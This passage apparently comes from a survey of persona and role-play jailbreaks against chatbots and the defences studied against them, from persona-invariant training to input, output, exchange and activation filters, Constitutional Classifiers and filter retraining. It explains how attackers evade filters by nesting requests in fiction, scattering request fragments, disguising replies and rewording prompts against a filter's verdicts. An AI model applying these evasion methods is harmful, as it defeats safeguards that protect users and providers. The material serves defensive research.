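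In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a version specifically for personas, which they call persona-invariant alignment. They aim to make a safe reply to any harmful request about as likely with a persona as without one. If the bookshop's model declines to name the murderer 98 times in 100 when a customer asks directly, but only 30 times in 100 when it plays the inspector, the training should raise the 30 towards 98.

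In mathematical terms, the researchers want to reduce the mutual information between persona and reply, which measures how much knowing the persona helps predict what the model will say. They can't calculate it directly, because that would require averaging over every possible persona. They can, however, prove that it is no greater than the average difference between replies with a persona and any fixed reference that ignores the persona. The model's replies without a persona serve as that reference, since models usually refuse harmful requests when users ask directly. This gives a training penalty:

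L(consistency) = average of KL(replies without a persona ‖ replies with a persona)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Training holds fixed the replies the model gives without a persona. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by weakening the model's direct refusals, lowering the 98 towards the 30.

The proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, from replies with a persona to replies without one. The researchers reversed it for training because the original form might teach the model a single stock refusal, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its result. The full objective adds two more familiar kinds of training, which teach the model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones and to imitate good answers to ordinary requests so that it stays useful.

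The training personas come from a self-play loop. An attacking program rewrites and combines persona descriptions, keeping those that get the most forbidden requests answered. The defending model trains against them, and the attacker then searches for personas that beat the improved model. The attacker also credits a persona when its later descendants succeed, so it is less likely to abandon a promising line too soon. Against the original Qwen model, the attacker's average success rate reached nearly 90% within 10 generations, while an earlier method needed more than 25. Many of these personas were universal jailbreaks, meaning they also worked on requests the attacker had not used in its search.

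For the main test, Li and colleagues used personas that a different method had developed against a different model. They compared persona-invariant training with each of the two familiar methods on its own:

| Training | Persona jailbreaks that succeeded, Qwen | Persona jailbreaks that succeeded, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
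| Preferring safe replies | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Imitating good replies | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Persona-invariant training | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

The improvement is large and carried over to unfamiliar personas, but most of it came from the rest of the training rather than the new penalty. When the researchers removed only the penalty, attack success was still just 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. A provider could therefore get much of the benefit by including many varied personas in ordinary safety training.

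The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests, though their general ability barely changed. On a role-play test, Qwen's score for staying true to a character went from 2.833 to 2.823, and Llama's from 2.692 to 2.632. Both models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters. The researchers measured only benign role-play, so they would not have detected any decline in how well the models play villains.

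*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by giving the model a permanent safe persona. Another model invents an honest, kind and capable character, then answers personality questionnaires and everyday dilemmas as that character would. The training data consists mostly of these answers, with a small number of refusals. The researchers hope the model will acquire the character's values instead of a habit of saying "I cannot".

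To test this, the researchers forced models to begin their replies with an agreeable phrase, which exploits a weakness already found in GPT-4. This raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of harmful answers from 6.5% to 65.1% when the model had standard safety training, and from 1.1% to 23.3% when it had safe-persona training. The safe persona thus protected more than the first few words of the reply.

The benefit was much less clear for two models that, like commercial chatbots, already had instruction and safety training. Under the forced opening, one gave harmful answers 28.6% of the time after safe-persona training and 17.2% after standard training. The other's rate was 1.9%, almost the same as the 2.0% before any extra training. A safe persona may therefore be more useful to a company building a new model than to one fixing a chatbot already in use.

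### Can a safe model still play a villain?

Many stories need a convincing villain, and a model that can't voice one tells worse stories. In principle, a model can play a villain safely. The bookshop's chatbot could play the murderer, gloating and threatening the inspector, without revealing which guest he is.

Persona-invariant training might not produce that scene. Its penalty compares whole replies, so when a model playing a villain receives a forbidden request, the training pulls both its voice and its decision to refuse towards the plain assistant's. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to assigned roles, would count that break in character as a failure. One of its roles is a game antagonist who must stay menacing and never admit that this is a game, but must de-escalate at once if the player sends a real safety signal. A model can fail this role by becoming a helpful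 assistant or by ignoring the player's distress.

Safety-trained models were already bad at playing villains before this kind of training appeared. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading models of the time played 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judging model deducted points whenever a performance contradicted the character's description. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good people and egoists, who are selfish but not malicious.

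Models lost the most points when portraying villains' deceit, hypocrisy and selfishness. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match with threats and shoving, while GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, wrote a wary battle of wits. Violence seems easier for models to portray than manipulation. They lost far fewer points playing Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, than Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*.

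Yi and colleagues blame safety training, noting that Claude models ranked low as villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the researchers didn't measure how strictly each company had trained its models. Two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, ranked below every Claude model. Manipulative characters may also be harder to write.

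Comparing one model before and after part of its training gives better evidence. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which rewards replies that people tend to prefer. The score gap between scenes with mostly moral characters and scenes with mostly immoral ones widened from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Faithfulness to the character's description rose slightly in the moral scenes, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell by nearly half in the immoral ones, from 13.44 to 7.01.

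Even so, the objection about storytelling is only partly right. The quality of the storyline in the immoral scenes rose from 26.66 to 39.95 after the same training, even though the villains became less true to their descriptions. Preference training also covers much more than safety, so the experiment can't show how much of that decline came from learning to refuse. The model already played moral characters better than immoral ones before the training.

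A method proposed by Jun and colleagues recovers some of the lost villainy without retraining. It calculates each next word twice, once from the full character description and once from a version without the immoral parts, then exaggerates the difference to bring out the immoral traits. Faithfulness in the immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. The share of the immoral characters' lines flagged by a separate safety model also rose, from 0.30% to 0.69% for Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% for Mistral.

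A villain can therefore become much more convincing while nearly all the dialogue stays acceptable. But the conversations were between models, with no user trying to extract anything forbidden, and the researchers warn that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain. They did not test their method on a model with persona-invariant training, so it is unclear whether one model can both resist persona jailbreaks and play a convincing manipulator.

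## How do filters recognise evasion that is written as fiction?

A provider can let the model play villains and use separate content filters, rather than the model's own refusals, to catch forbidden material. This is difficult because most people who ask a chatbot to play a character want nothing forbidden, but their messages look much like those of people seeking forbidden material.

### Role-play is a poor warning sign

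Shen and colleagues compared the jailbreaks and ordinary prompts in their 2023 collection. They turned each prompt into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the prompts so that similar ones lay near each other. Most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts also asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character, so a filter that compares meanings will struggle to distinguish them from jailbreaks.

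Role-play is common in jailbreaks, but also in a great many innocent messages, so its presence does little to help a filter tell them apart. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts jailbreaks into seven families, lists role-play among the most used approaches and groups it with requests hidden in jokes, stories or imagined scenarios.

The wording of a role-play prompt is a poor guide to whether it will work. In *Detection, Creation, and Evaluation of Role-Play based Jailbreak Attacks*, an undated poster from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Johnson and Kagal had GPT-3.5 write new role-play prompts and tried each with 15 to 20 harmful requests. They then trained six kinds of classifier to predict which prompts had succeeded, and the classifiers did poorly. Successful and unsuccessful prompts were equally similar to known role-play jailbreaks, with an average score of 0.77 out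 of 1. The researchers started with only about 75 known examples, so more data might help. Programs that judged the chatbot's replies did much better, and the best was right 98% of the time.

An invented example makes the filter designs easier to compare. A bookshop's chatbot is not allowed to give away endings. A customer asks it to play the retired inspector from a mystery novel, having tea with his niece. The niece asks what the country house was like in the snow, and he describes it. Then she asks why he no longer takes sugar, and he replies that Dr Hale put the poison in the sugar bowl. The customer now knows who the murderer is, although nobody has used the word "murderer" or asked about the ending.

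### Checking the user's message

The simplest filter compares each message with a list of forbidden words. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), such filters are common because they cost little to run, but users can easily get past them by paraphrasing or by spreading a request over several messages. If the bookshop's list contained "murderer", "killer" and "ending", the filter would not block anything the niece asked. But it would block a customer who wanted a book about killer whales, much as AI Dungeon's filter flagged a mention of an 8-year-old laptop.

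A trained input classifier learns from examples of permitted and forbidden messages, so it can recognise forbidden requests that contain none of the listed words. Given enough examples, the bookshop's classifier might flag a customer who asks which guest to stop trusting by chapter nine. It would still pass the question about sugar, which is harmless on its own. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports this weakness in a filter that processes each prompt independently. The filter also missed some requests for persuasive misinformation phrased as ordinary writing tasks. Some of its apparent errors were faults in the test, which labelled as harmful both the phrase "wipe out the competition" and a request for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a fictional hobbit.

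Classifiers learn from the attacks in their training data, so they may miss new kinds of prompt. Broadening their coverage may also make them block more harmless messages.

If everyone on a service role-plays, a filter needs some sign of evasion other than role-play itself. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a platform where medical students interview a chatbot that plays a patient. Small language models, trained on experts' ratings, score each student's message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the case. A second program uses the four scores to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The researchers tested it on 281 messages from 11 conversations it had not encountered before. The reported rates for the best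 version imply that it caught 50 of the 61 jailbreak attempts and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 220 messages.

That is a respectable result for a filter that can't use the persona as a clue. However, the researchers counted rude and off-topic messages as jailbreak attempts, and off-topic messages are much easier to identify in a medical interview than in an open-ended story.

### Checking the reply

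An output filter can ignore the story and check what the model has written. If a fictional chemist explains a real procedure, the reply still contains that procedure. In the bookshop example, an output filter with a list of the murderers in the shop's novels would flag the sentence about Dr Hale. A word list or input classifier would already have let the whole conversation through.

Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still writing it, so the filter has to judge the reply before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handled this. After each token, the filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate crosses a threshold. A story could therefore begin harmlessly and be cut off partway through. The later stages of training score the filter on its highest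 estimate so far as well as its latest one, because nobody can take back text that a user has already read.

The system has to cut off a reply promptly once the filter flags it. During Anthropic's tests, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which for a time made one jailbreak look universal.

The external filters available in 2023 were weak. Shen and colleagues tested three on ChatGPT, some checking the reply and others the question. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the jailbreaks' average attack success rate by only 0.091, from 0.685. The other two lowered it by 0.030 and 0.019. OpenAI's service did much better against the most effective prompt, lowering its success rate by 0.431. The researchers suspected that the filters' training data was too narrow. They gave the example of a reply that suggested what hateful material to create but contained no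 explicit hate speech.

Output filters can also miss replies that make sense only alongside the prompt. Suppose the inspector and his niece had earlier named the house guests after garden birds. If he then said that the heron poisoned the sugar, a filter that read only his reply could not detect that the heron was a guest.

### Reading the exchange as a whole

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which checked prompts and replies separately, had this weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past them by having the model disguise its replies, or by scattering the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text. The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, always together with the preceding conversation. Such a filter could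 work out that the heron is Dr Hale. It can also catch a scattered request once the model begins to put the pieces together.

Disguising a request also gives the user worse answers, because handling the disguise takes some of the model's effort. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two is a concern for providers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the answers less.

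An exchange classifier still has to intervene at the right moment. If the bookshop's filter stops the conversation at the question about snow, it also cuts off innocent tea-party scenes. If it waits until the inspector begins to explain the sugar, it has only a few words in which to stop the explanation.

### Separating the request from the story

Some methods try to remove the fictional wrapper before judging the request. *CCFC* (2025) has a language model reduce each prompt to one line stating what the user wants, ignoring any role-play or formatting instructions. The system then prepares two versions of the prompt, one with only that line and one with the line before and after the original text. If a customer asked the inspector outright to tell his niece who did it, the extracted line would be "Who is the murderer?", and the shop's rule would plainly apply. If the customer asked the question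 about sugar instead, the extracted line would only be about sugar.

Removing the story can also make an innocent request look worse. A novelist may want a poisoning scene that conveys dread and contains no usable chemistry, but "how does the poisoner do it?" sounds like a request for instructions. The method may be prone to this mistake because it instructs the extracting model to look for "core harmful intent", which assumes there is some.

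*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a request can be reconstructed from a summary. One program turns the prompt into a structured summary, a second rewrites the request from that summary alone, and a third compares the result with the original. If two different requests produce the same summary, the second program cannot recover the difference between them. When a user has hidden something harmful in an odd arrangement of text, some of it is likely to be lost, and the mismatch raises suspicion.

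A well-told story may come through this process intact, so *DoubtProbe* also has a model judge the meaning of the original prompt. The results suggest that attacks in plain language remain harder to stop. The success rate of attacks hidden in code-like structures fell from 0.152 to 0.001, while on a more general set of jailbreaks it fell from 0.293 to 0.100. The system wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless prompts. As Yin and colleagues point out, any filter that has to interpret a prompt can be misled by the same framing as the chatbot.

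Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, look for a prompt's framing in the model's activations. They built pairs of prompts that express the same goal in different settings, and others that put different goals in the same setting. They used these pairs to train a small add-on program to represent the goal and the framing as two separate sets of numbers. A detector then flags unusual framing, and it improved on earlier detectors across several families of models.

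The researchers also offer a simple mathematical account of why framing works. The model complies when

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

Here r is the rewards of doing the task, b is the penalties, and U is a threshold the model has learned. F is the framing, and ω(F) is the weight it gives each consideration. At the bookshop, naming the murderer pleases the customer and breaks a rule with or without the tea party, but the tea party changes how much the rule counts. This is more a way of thinking about jailbreaks than a description of what models have been shown to compute, but it explains why the detector concentrates on F. On a character platform, where nearly every message has a fictional frame, detection would depend heavily on which frames the detector had learned to treat as normal.

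### Reading the model's internal activity

A chatbot that answers a forbidden request in character may still have registered that the request was harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and presented both with and without role-play. They compared the average activations for the two kinds of request in two places, at the words of the request and at the markers that introduce the model's reply. Their measure of what survives the role-play is

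⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where r is the difference between harmful and harmless requests without role-play and δ is the difference with it. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A score near 1 means that the original difference is still about as strong, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains.

The difference stayed strong at the request even when role-play had overcome the refusal. It shrank at the start of the reply, and where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, it was weaker when the model complied than when it still refused. Reversing some of the changes that role-play had caused inside the model brought refusals back, so these changes influence the answer. A detector could look for the difference at the request, before the model starts to reply. But it would have to classify single messages, which is harder than finding a difference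 between the averages of two groups.

Chowdhury and colleagues varied the persona, the scenario and the instructions separately. An element with little effect on its own could matter a good deal when the others were present. A filter that scores each element and adds up the scores may therefore underestimate their combined effect.

Kadali and Papalexakis found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced different internal patterns in several open models. They used these patterns to identify the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, skipping those layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts, and the model behaved normally on 94% of harmless prompts.

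Harmless prompts that contain alarming words are a particular problem for detectors of this kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of someone who wants to bake a bomb-shaped cake. Their detector records which known prompts a new prompt most resembles at each layer of the model. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near forbidden requests and move towards harmless prompts in later layers. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

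An older activation detector caught almost nothing when attackers had full access to it and designed prompts to defeat it. Users of commercial chatbots don't have that access. Character platforms that rent another company's model usually don't have it either, so they can't add this kind of detector themselves.

At the bookshop, an activation detector might react as early as the question about sugar, if the model was already using information about the poisoner. But the shop would first have to train the detector on conversations that give away endings, because one trained to recognise weapons or fraud would be unlikely to react to spoilers.

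### Six filters against ten jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026; first posted December 2025) compares several of these designs directly. The team, led by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested ten known jailbreak methods and six filters on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

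Two of the ten methods rely on nested fictional scenes. One, DeepInception, worked on only 5% of requests to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The other, ReNeLLM, which also rewrites the request, worked on 76% when no filter was present. The table shows how the filters handled both ReNeLLM on GPT-4o and requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | ReNeLLM prompts flagged | Replies to ReNeLLM flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
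|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 29% | 57% | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 93% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 85% | 98% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3% | does not check replies | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 97% | 97% | 99% | 14% |

Some filters caught far fewer harmful requests when the requests were written as fiction. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 77% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of the same kind of request in ReNeLLM's scenes, though it did better on the chatbot's replies. The detection rate of GradSafe, which examines how the model's internal settings would have to change for it to agree to a request, fell from 97% to 3%. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify harmful content, lost only a few points. InjecGuard improved, presumably because its makers trained it to spot manipulative prompts rather than harmful topics.

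Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every method they tested. PromptGuard is weak evidence for this because it also flagged every harmless request. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard because of the results from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the team used as a judge. When o3 checked both prompt and reply, no method got more than 9% of harmful requests past it. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample, while LlamaGuard took 0.03 seconds. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones (one asked for a poem about the Holocaust), so ordinary conversations would probably set off fewer false alarms.

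Some of the detailed results should be read with caution. In a few cases, the reported share of requests that passed both checks is larger than the share that passed one of them, which is impossible. The filters also detected prompts from Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually over a conversation, at almost exactly the same rates as plain harmful requests, so the team may have tested the filters on the underlying requests rather than the conversations. If so, the study provides little evidence about whether an input filter can catch a story that gradually becomes harmful.

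A larger limitation is that the attacks were published methods designed to overcome the model's own refusals, not to get past the filters. In a small additional experiment, the team let one method use the OpenAI filter's verdicts when revising its prompts. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter, and it needed only one or two more rounds of revision on average. The experiment covered only one filter and one small model, but it shows that a detection rate for a fixed set of known attacks can greatly overstate a filter's protection against someone who keeps rewording a message until it gets through.

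### Constitutional Classifiers

To train Anthropic's filters, Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow an explanation of school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them as known types of jailbreak, and a model invents further attacks, some of them long conversations. The filters learn from all these examples and from a set of ordinary harmless messages. Anthropic tested the filters by paying people to adapt their attacks to get past them.

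The bookshop could do the same with a constitution that permits talk about the setting, the mood and the first few chapters but forbids naming the murderer. A model could then write hundreds of fictional tea parties, toasts and letters, some of which give away the ending. Since both the permitted and the forbidden examples would be fiction, the filter would have to learn to recognise the giveaway rather than the fictional scene around it.

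For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a success. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, using methods that included role-play and the DAN prompt. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded questions to sound innocent, or prompted very long replies that scored points with the automatic grader but were not necessarily much help.

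With safety training alone, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of the participants' prompts. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The 3,000 hours of human effort applied only to the prototype, which was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a cheaper version to filter content about chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%.

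In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two and had people attack four designs, this time with eight questions. They counted a serious weakness when a jailbreak got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Added computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
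|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, with activation probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage design saves money by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a larger one. The small classifier can't refuse anything by itself, so it does little harm if it is oversensitive.

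The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed, which costs almost nothing extra. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to set it off. Its training also lets it treat a harmless opening as harmless even when the conversation later turns bad, which suits stories that begin innocently. When the probe is suspicious, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

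final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The evidence that the final design lowers costs is much stronger than the evidence that it improves protection. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is hardly distinguishable from two in 226,000. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours, but they also found none that fully defeated the two-stage design without the probe. Experts outside the programme did find one that fully defeated the two-stage design, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

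All of these filters screen for information about weapons capable of mass casualties, which few novels or role-plays need in any detail. A filter for sexual or violent content would have to separate forbidden scenes from permitted ones that use much the same words, characters and plots. The 0.05% refusal rate therefore does not indicate how often such a filter would interrupt an ordinary story.

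## How fast can a filter be updated when a new method appears?

Once a provider has examples of a new jailbreak, it can retrain a small filter against it in less than a day. Discovering the jailbreak, and deploying the new filter without interrupting ordinary conversations, can take much longer.

### From a leak to a new filter

Suppose customers of the bookshop discover that its chatbot will name a novel's murderer if they ask it for the eulogy at the inspector's funeral. The shop first has to notice that endings are leaking, perhaps because a customer complains. It then collects enough of these eulogies to find what they have in common, and retrains the filter on them or rewrites its rules. Next, it tests the new version on innocent conversations to check that customers who only want a sad speech can still get one. Finally, it deploys the new version everywhere the chatbot runs. The eulogy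 request keeps working until the shop has finished all five stages.

The shop could retrain the chatbot's model instead, but that would be slower. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A change to the model could also affect everything else it does, so the provider has more to check. A filter only has to sort messages, which a much smaller model can do. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* a filter sold by Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen. It has 1.7 billion parameters, and Sangfor can retrain it in about six hours on eight processors.

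### How quickly an unchanged filter goes out of date

A filter learns from messages people were sending when its developer collected the training data. As users adopt new jailbreaks and their innocent messages change too, that data becomes less representative, a change researchers call distribution shift. In a test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the filter LlamaGuard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests in three disguises that were not in its training data. The test compared familiar and unfamiliar prompts at a single moment, so it doesn't show how fast a filter declines.

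Piet and colleagues measured the decline over time using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted reusable prompts and voted on them. The researchers found 76 suitable prompts in 188 archived copies of the site. Nobody had recorded how often people used each prompt, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten prompts for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who favour prompts with the most votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favour prompts that are gaining votes fastest. The other 900 jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, which the team relabelled by hand. Most of the prompts were templates with a blank for the user's request. The team filled each blank with a different harmful request so that a detector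 could not succeed by memorising the requests.

A detector trained on the first month of data and left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That is still a low rate, but users presumably share the jailbreaks that get through and drop the rest.

The researchers removed from the data 1,036 prompts that worked for only one purpose, many of them long stories written to get explicit content. The results therefore apply to reusable wrappers, such as the DAN persona, and not to one-off stories. The researchers also dated each JailbreakChat prompt from the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the time between a prompt's invention and its greatest popularity, when a fast response would help most.

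### Retraining a filter on its own labels

Having people label each week's messages to retrain the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling. Each week, the current detector labelled the new messages, and the researchers added them to the training data as if every label were correct. They then trained the next detector on everything collected so far.

With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, or one harmless message in a thousand, a detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut this to 0.3%, the same rate as retraining on human labels. Monthly retraining was just as effective as weekly retraining on the final month of data.

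Self-labelling succeeds when jailbreaks change gradually. If the bookshop's filter has learned to catch eulogies for the inspector, it will probably also catch eulogies for his sergeant. Once those are in the training data, the next version may recognise a retirement speech. But if customers suddenly start asking for crosswords in which the murderer's name is an answer, the filter will label the crosswords harmless, and the next version will learn to make the same mistake.

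To test how well detection copes with abrupt change, the researchers used two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that looked nothing like the human-written ones in their data. Among the jailbreaks that got a harmful reply, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

Self-labelling also needs a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the false positive rate was 0.3%.

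| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining interval | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

With only a week of labelled data and monthly updates, self-labelling achieved almost nothing. Using less of the later data or a smaller detector also weakened the results. A detector retrained on only the half of the data it was least sure about missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than if it had never been retrained. A detector about a third the size missed 5.4% with its own labels and 0.3% with human ones. Self-labelling therefore matched human labelling with a fairly large detector, a full month of careful labelling and all the later data, and a provider that cuts back on any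 of these may lose most of the benefit.

### Testing a suspected wrapper

To find jailbreaks that self-labelling would miss, Piet and colleagues developed "active monitoring", which tests what a prompt does, regardless of its wording. It starts with messages that have already received a harmful reply. A language model separates the suspected wrapper from the request inside it. The system then puts ten known harmful requests into the wrapper, one at a time, each involving a different kind of harm. It sends each combination to a small model that normally refuses those requests. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the wrapper as a jailbreak.

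The bookshop could do the same with the eulogy. It would keep the funeral scene, replace the request for the murderer's name with requests for ten other secrets, such as who inherits the house or which suitor the heroine marries, and count how many the chatbot reveals.

Counting different kinds of harm helps to separate universal jailbreaks from other prompts that produce harmful replies. A long story written for one forbidden scene tends to produce that scene whatever request the system inserts, so all ten replies contain the same kind of harm and the monitor ignores the story. This is correct for a test of reusability, but it means active monitoring would miss many successful role-play evasions.

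At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that got a harmful reply and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks, but the monitor caught far more of the unfamiliar computer-generated ones (51% of one kind and 79% of the other). The monitor also caught three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed.

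Active monitoring can't protect against the first use of a jailbreak, because it starts from a harmful reply. It would also produce many false alarms on a busy service, about 10,000 for every million harmless messages. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the filter's training data.

The researchers assume that each jailbreak is a single message and that users don't adapt to the detector. Neither assumption fits the contest very well by 2026. Many of the stronger attacks now develop over a conversation, and in the earlier test by Xin and colleagues, an attacker who could use a filter's verdicts got past it far more often. The researchers also assume that a message's correct label never changes. A provider that began to allow love scenes between adults would need new human labels, because its filter would keep labelling those scenes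 by the old rule.

More recent methods raise an alarm when incoming messages as a whole begin to change. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tracks the scores a filter assigns. It detected a switch to real jailbreak text in 17 of 20 test conditions, after an average of about 33 monitoring steps. Each switch in the tests was abrupt, however, and real users may adopt a method more gradually. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a similar alarm that doesn't require data on whether the attacks succeeded. It alerts the provider that the filter may need new training data, while the filter continues to check individual messages.

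### Learning from one example

A provider that notices a jailbreak early will have few examples of it. In *RAPID RESPONSE*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Anthropic, tested how much a filter can learn from a single example. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so the researchers reasoned that a provider might do better to repair its defences quickly than to try to make them perfect.

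In their method, a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises how it works, and writes a variant for a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at variants for each of six attack strategies, including requests nested in invented scenes and conversations that escalate gradually. They then used the variants and harmless messages in five kinds of defence.

| Defence | What the provider changes | Result |
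|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the filter model further on the jailbreaks and variants | Largest reduction in successful attacks, with little increase in refusals of harmless messages |
| Text patterns | Has a model write search patterns that match the jailbreaks | Strong against the same strategies, much weaker against altered versions |
| Meaning-based classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | Also lost much of its effect against altered versions |
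| Examples in the prompt | Shows the filter the five most similar known jailbreaks with each message | Lost less of its effect against altered versions |
| Protective text | Adds wording to the user's message that is meant to neutralise the attack | Sometimes worked better against altered versions than against the originals |

Retraining the filter from one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on less similar ones. These are averages across three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. Adding the full set of generated variants to the training data lowered the average success rate across both groups of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%.

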